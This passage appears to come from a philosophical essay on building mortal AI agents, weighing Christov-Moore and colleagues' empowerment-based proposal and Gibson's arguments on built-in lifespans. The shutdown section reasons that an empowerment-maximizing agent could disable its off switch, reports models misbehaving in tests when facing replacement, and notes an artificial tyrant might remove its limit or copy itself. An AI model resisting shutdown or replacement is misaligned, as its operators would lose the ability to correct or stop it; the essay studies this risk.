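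They explain the result entirely by the trade-off between two kinds of variety, without referring to the agent's own death. It is also doubtful that the agent cares about its pet. With β at 1, it gains from any unpredictability in the world, including the pet's position. A curtain blowing behind the fence could have had the same effect. In another of their simulations, a similar preference could draw an agent into a room where it moved at random whatever it did. This drive would not have led the agent to close the fence if the pet had been safer behind it.

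In both studies, the agents helped only when the designers had built some aspect of the other agent's condition into the helper's goal. This only weakly supports the idea that care comes from mortality. It fits better with the simpler view that an agent helps others when their condition is part of what it wants, as Paul's condition is part of what Ines wants.

### Shutdown and built-in lifespans

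Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share our priorities.

By definition, permanent shutdown leaves an agent with 0 bits of empowerment, the lowest possible score. An agent that maximizes its empowerment therefore has a reason to disable its off switch if doing so would keep even one other option open. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that a regard for irreversible harm would make their agents cautious, and it might well stop one from gambling with other people's lives. But the agent's own shutdown would also be irreversible, so the same regard could lead it to resist being shut down.

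Backups would reduce this danger, because an agent that expects someone to restart it next week loses only a week by being switched off. Anthropic said it was keeping old weights partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But the more confident an agent is of being restored, the less mortal it is in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues think gives rise to care. Their proposal requires an agent that fears permanent failure, but its operators still need it to accept being switched off.

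Making an agent mortal may also harm the agent. Gibson asks whether designers who could create an ageless artificial person should instead build in an irreversible shutdown, perhaps on a certain date or after a certain number of tasks. He compares this to altering an embryo so that the child will live for forty years instead of eighty. He thinks the shutdown would be worse for the machine than the alteration would be for the child, because the child was going to die anyway, whereas the machine might not have had to.

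Gibson argues that adding a shutdown date to a machine could leave it the same individual, much as changing the colour of its display would. This answers a possible objection that a machine built to expire would be a different individual, which would never have existed without its expiry date and so has no grounds for complaint. If it would be a different individual, designers would still have to decide which of two possible machines to create, and he thinks many of the same considerations would apply.

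Gibson then considers whether a lifespan could be good for the machine. He answers the familiar worry about endless delay by saying that nobody has to build a machine that procrastinates. He adds that if the machine became hopelessly bored, it could choose to end its life.

The other reasons to limit a machine's lifespan concern people more than the machine. An ageless machine would need electricity and repairs indefinitely, and if it were morally important, people might have to keep providing them. A limit might also end an artificial tyrant's rule, although Gibson points out that the tyrant might remove the limit or copy itself first. He concludes that a built-in lifespan may be prudent, but that prudence does not justify harming the machine in this way.

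His objection does not apply directly to the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, because those agents can fail but need not have a fixed lifespan. Gibson's ageless machine would count as mortal by their definition, since it could run out of power or be damaged beyond repair. But they hope to create a "who", an agent to which its own condition matters. If they succeeded, damaging the agent or switching it off could wrong it, even if nobody had given it a fixed lifespan.
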